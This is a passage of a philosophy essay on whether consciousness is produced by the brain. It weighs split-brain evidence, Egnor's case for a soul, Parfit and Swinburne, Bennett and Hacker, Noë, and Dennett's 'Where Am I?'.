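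Someone may object that James's theory fits the evidence only because its defenders have adjusted it. Suppose a person starts with half their confidence in the production view and divides the other half equally among three versions of the transmission view. In the first, damage only blocks expression; in the second, it removes a filter and improves the mind; in the third, it alters what comes through. If the probability of impaired judgement is zero under the first two versions and 0.9 under the third, it averages 0.3 under the transmission view. With a probability of 0.9 under the production view, the odds again become three to one for production.

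That whole shift in probability comes from the failure of the first two versions. Production started at one half and the third version at one sixth, so the odds between them were three to one, and they still are. The evidence has refuted the simpler versions of the transmission view but has not counted against the best one. A fair comparison would also divide the production view into versions, because some of those have failed too, such as any that required both hemispheres.

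Repeated findings also add less evidence than they seem to. Two independent findings that each favoured production by three to one would together favour it by nine to one. But someone who has learned that frontal damage changes one person's character will expect it to change another's, whether or not they think the brain produces consciousness, so the second case adds little evidence for either view.

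The remaining question is how likely each view was to begin with. Gennaro and Fishman argue that the production view is simpler, because it needs only brains, whereas its rivals add a soul or a separate source of consciousness. Lycan agrees that simplicity is a reason to prefer a theory, but thinks it should only break ties, after people have settled nearly everything else, including whether experiences seem different from brain activity. Idealists can also claim simplicity, since they need only mind.

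James's argument that production is just as mysterious reduces the production view's advantage but does not eliminate it. His theory also leaves the link between brain and experience unexplained, and it adds a source of consciousness that nobody has observed apart from the brain. To make up for this, it would have to succeed somewhere that the production view does not. Someone who starts with odds of four to one against production, perhaps because they think matter could never produce experience, will still have those odds after any amount of evidence that both views predict equally.

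An observation that one view predicts better than the other could change that. If an outside mind influenced the brain, neurons might sometimes fire without sufficient physical cause. Gennaro and Fishman treat the absence of such observations as evidence against the soul, but this evidence is weak because nobody can monitor every neuron and its surroundings closely enough to rule out a small effect. Lycan also points out that a dualist could hold that the same action has both a physical and a mental cause, each sufficient on its own. In that case, the absence of unexplained firing would not count against the soul, but the soul would also make no observable difference.

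### Unity as evidence for a soul

Descartes argued that the mind has no parts, because he could find none when he considered himself as a thinking thing. He held that any body can be divided, but that losing a foot takes nothing away from the mind. On this reasoning, a surgeon who cuts the corpus callosum divides the patient's brain but not the patient's mind.

The neurosurgeon Michael Egnor argues that split-brain patients show the mind is more than the brain. In Mind Matters' *Conundrum* (2025), he describes work by Alice Cronin-Golomb in which one hemisphere saw a single picture, such as a violin, and the other saw three, such as an artist's palette, a toilet plunger and a light bulb. Patients had to choose which of the three went with the single picture. Egnor says they almost always could, although no part of the brain had seen both pictures. He infers that something outside the brain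 was aware of both.

According to the summary of the 1986 paper, patients scored well above chance, and about as well as when one hemisphere did the whole task. The paper's title attributes the result to "subcortical transfer", meaning that information crossed through structures beneath the cortex. Egnor replies that these routes contain only about 1,500 fibres, compared with 200 million in the corpus callosum, and carry about one bit a second. He credits both figures to Pinto.

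Even at one bit a second, a choice might not take long. Choosing one of three pictures requires log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The hemispheres would need to exchange more than this, because neither knows what the other has seen, but picking one of 16 rough categories takes only four bits, or four seconds. If the patients answered almost instantly, as Egnor says, four seconds is too long. His argument therefore depends on precise response times, on the figure of one bit a second being right, and on patients not cueing themselves.

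Egnor has more difficulty explaining why the shared mind fails at simpler tasks. After her corpus callosum was cut, TJ usually failed to locate touches across her hands, while BT, who still had a centimetre of his, made no mistakes. If an immaterial mind were aware of what both hemispheres receive, it should not need that centimetre. Egnor and his co-author Denyse O'Leary say that surgery divides perception but not thought. But the mind must have access to both pictures to match the violin with the palette, so it is unclear why it could not also compare two touches. Physical transfer explains this more easily, because some information may cross by the remaining routes while other information needs the corpus callosum.

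Hershenov and Taylor defend the soul in the opposite way. They think one soul could have two streams of consciousness, because thoughts can interact in a soul only when the matching parts of the brain do. They compare this to forgetting a name, which nobody thinks gives a person a different soul. If a soul can lack access to thoughts it has at other times, it might also lack access to some of the thoughts it has now.

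This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a divided mind refutes the soul. It also means that unity after surgery is not evidence for the soul, because the theory fits division just as well. Egnor could still claim that unity supports a soul that must remain unified, but then a clear demonstration of two streams of consciousness would refute his claim.

Derek Parfit used divided minds to argue that there is no soul. He imagined a patient looking at a screen that is red on one side and blue on the other. Asked how many colours she sees, she writes "Only one" with both hands. Asked which, she writes "Red" with one hand and "Blue" with the other. He also imagined a student who can disconnect his hemispheres during a physics exam, work on two solutions at once, and then reconnect his hemispheres and remember working on both. Parfit thought each stream of consciousness would be unified,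 but that its unity could not be explained by one person having all the experiences in it, since the same person would be having the experiences in the other stream too. He concluded that a person is nothing over and above a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events.

The philosopher Richard Swinburne uses an imagined transplant to argue the opposite. Suppose surgeons put each of your hemispheres into a different body, and both patients wake up with your memories. Swinburne thinks that one of them might be you and the other not, and that someone could know everything about the tissue and the memories without knowing which one is you. He argues that the missing fact must concern where your soul went. Parfit replied that there may be no missing fact. If we know how each patient is connected to you, asking which one is you may be like asking whether a club that re-forms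 years later is the same club.

Swinburne's argument persuades only those who already feel sure that the question must have an answer. Parfit's reply has the advantage of relying only on what both sides accept, but it requires a belief about ourselves to be false that most people find hard to give up. No split-brain experiment could decide between the two views, because Swinburne and Parfit agree about everything the patients would do and say.

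### Whether consciousness is in the head

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to say that consciousness is in the brain, whatever produces it. In 2003 the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued that only a whole human being or other animal can see, think or be conscious. An animal needs its brain to do these things, as a plane needs its engines to fly, but it is the whole plane that flies. They call it a "mereological fallacy" (from the Greek for "part") to attribute to a brain what makes sense only of the creature that has it.

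They are right about how people ordinarily talk, and their point is a good reason not to treat a hemisphere as a small person who watches and decides. But it still makes sense to search for a location. A person digests lunch, and the digestion takes place in the gut. Similarly, a person may be the one who sees red while the process that seeing red most directly depends on takes place in the cortex. John Searle also objected that behaviour is our evidence that someone is conscious, not what being conscious consists in. If consciousness consisted in behaviour, it would make no sense to wonder whether a surgically isolated hemisphere has experiences.

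The philosopher Alexander Pruss, in *Animalism and Brains*, argues that a human animal could plausibly survive the loss of everything except its brain. If so, after such a loss the conscious creature would occupy the same place as its brain, even if Bennett and Hacker are right that only whole animals are conscious. In ordinary life the creature would still be larger than its brain.

Alva Noë's challenge is more radical because he thinks experience itself extends beyond the brain. On his account, seeing is something a person does by moving and exploring, more like dancing than digestion. Seeing a tomato as round partly consists of knowing how its appearance would change if one walked around it. He cites experiments in which scientists rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally serves hearing, and the ferrets responded to lights as if they saw them.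 Noë argues that an experience is visual because of how the brain, body and surroundings interact, not because of which piece of cortex is active.

The usual reply is that people dream vividly while lying still with their eyes closed. Stimulating the cortex can also make people see flashes of light that aren't there. Noë answers that dreams are less stable and detailed than waking perception, and that dreamers have spent years interacting with the world. Both points may be true, but they suggest that the body and world help to shape experience, not that they are part of it at every moment. His argument has the same gap as the argument from damage, because ordinary seeing could depend on the body and its surroundings without taking place there.

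Daniel Dennett's 1978 story "Where Am I?" separates the location of a brain from that of a point of view. Surgeons remove Dennett's brain and keep it in a vat in Houston, with radio links to every nerve in his body. He looks at it but cannot make himself believe that he is in the vat looking out. His body then travels to Tulsa to recover a buried warhead, and he feels that he is underground there. When the radio links fail, he suddenly feels that he is in Houston, although his brain has not moved.

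Dennett's story is a problem for one of Lycan's suggestions on behalf of dualists. To make it easier to understand how a soul could affect a body, Lycan proposes that immaterial minds are located where they feel located, in the head behind the eyes. In the story, that feeling follows the eyes to Tulsa, while the brain, where damage could affect the mind, stays in the vat. The feeling of being somewhere is therefore a poor guide to where the substrate of consciousness is. It is part of a person's experience, and the brain constructs it mainly from sensory input.

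Someone who locates consciousness in the brain can accept all this and say that Dennett's experiences took place in Houston but were about Tulsa. This answer becomes less natural later in the story, when Dennett learns that technicians have built a computer that copies everything his brain does. He switches between the two without noticing a difference. A functionalist will say that his consciousness can now occur in either the brain or the computer. An identity theorist who ties experience to living tissue can answer that the computer only behaves as if it were Dennett, and that a perfect copy with no experience would also report no change.
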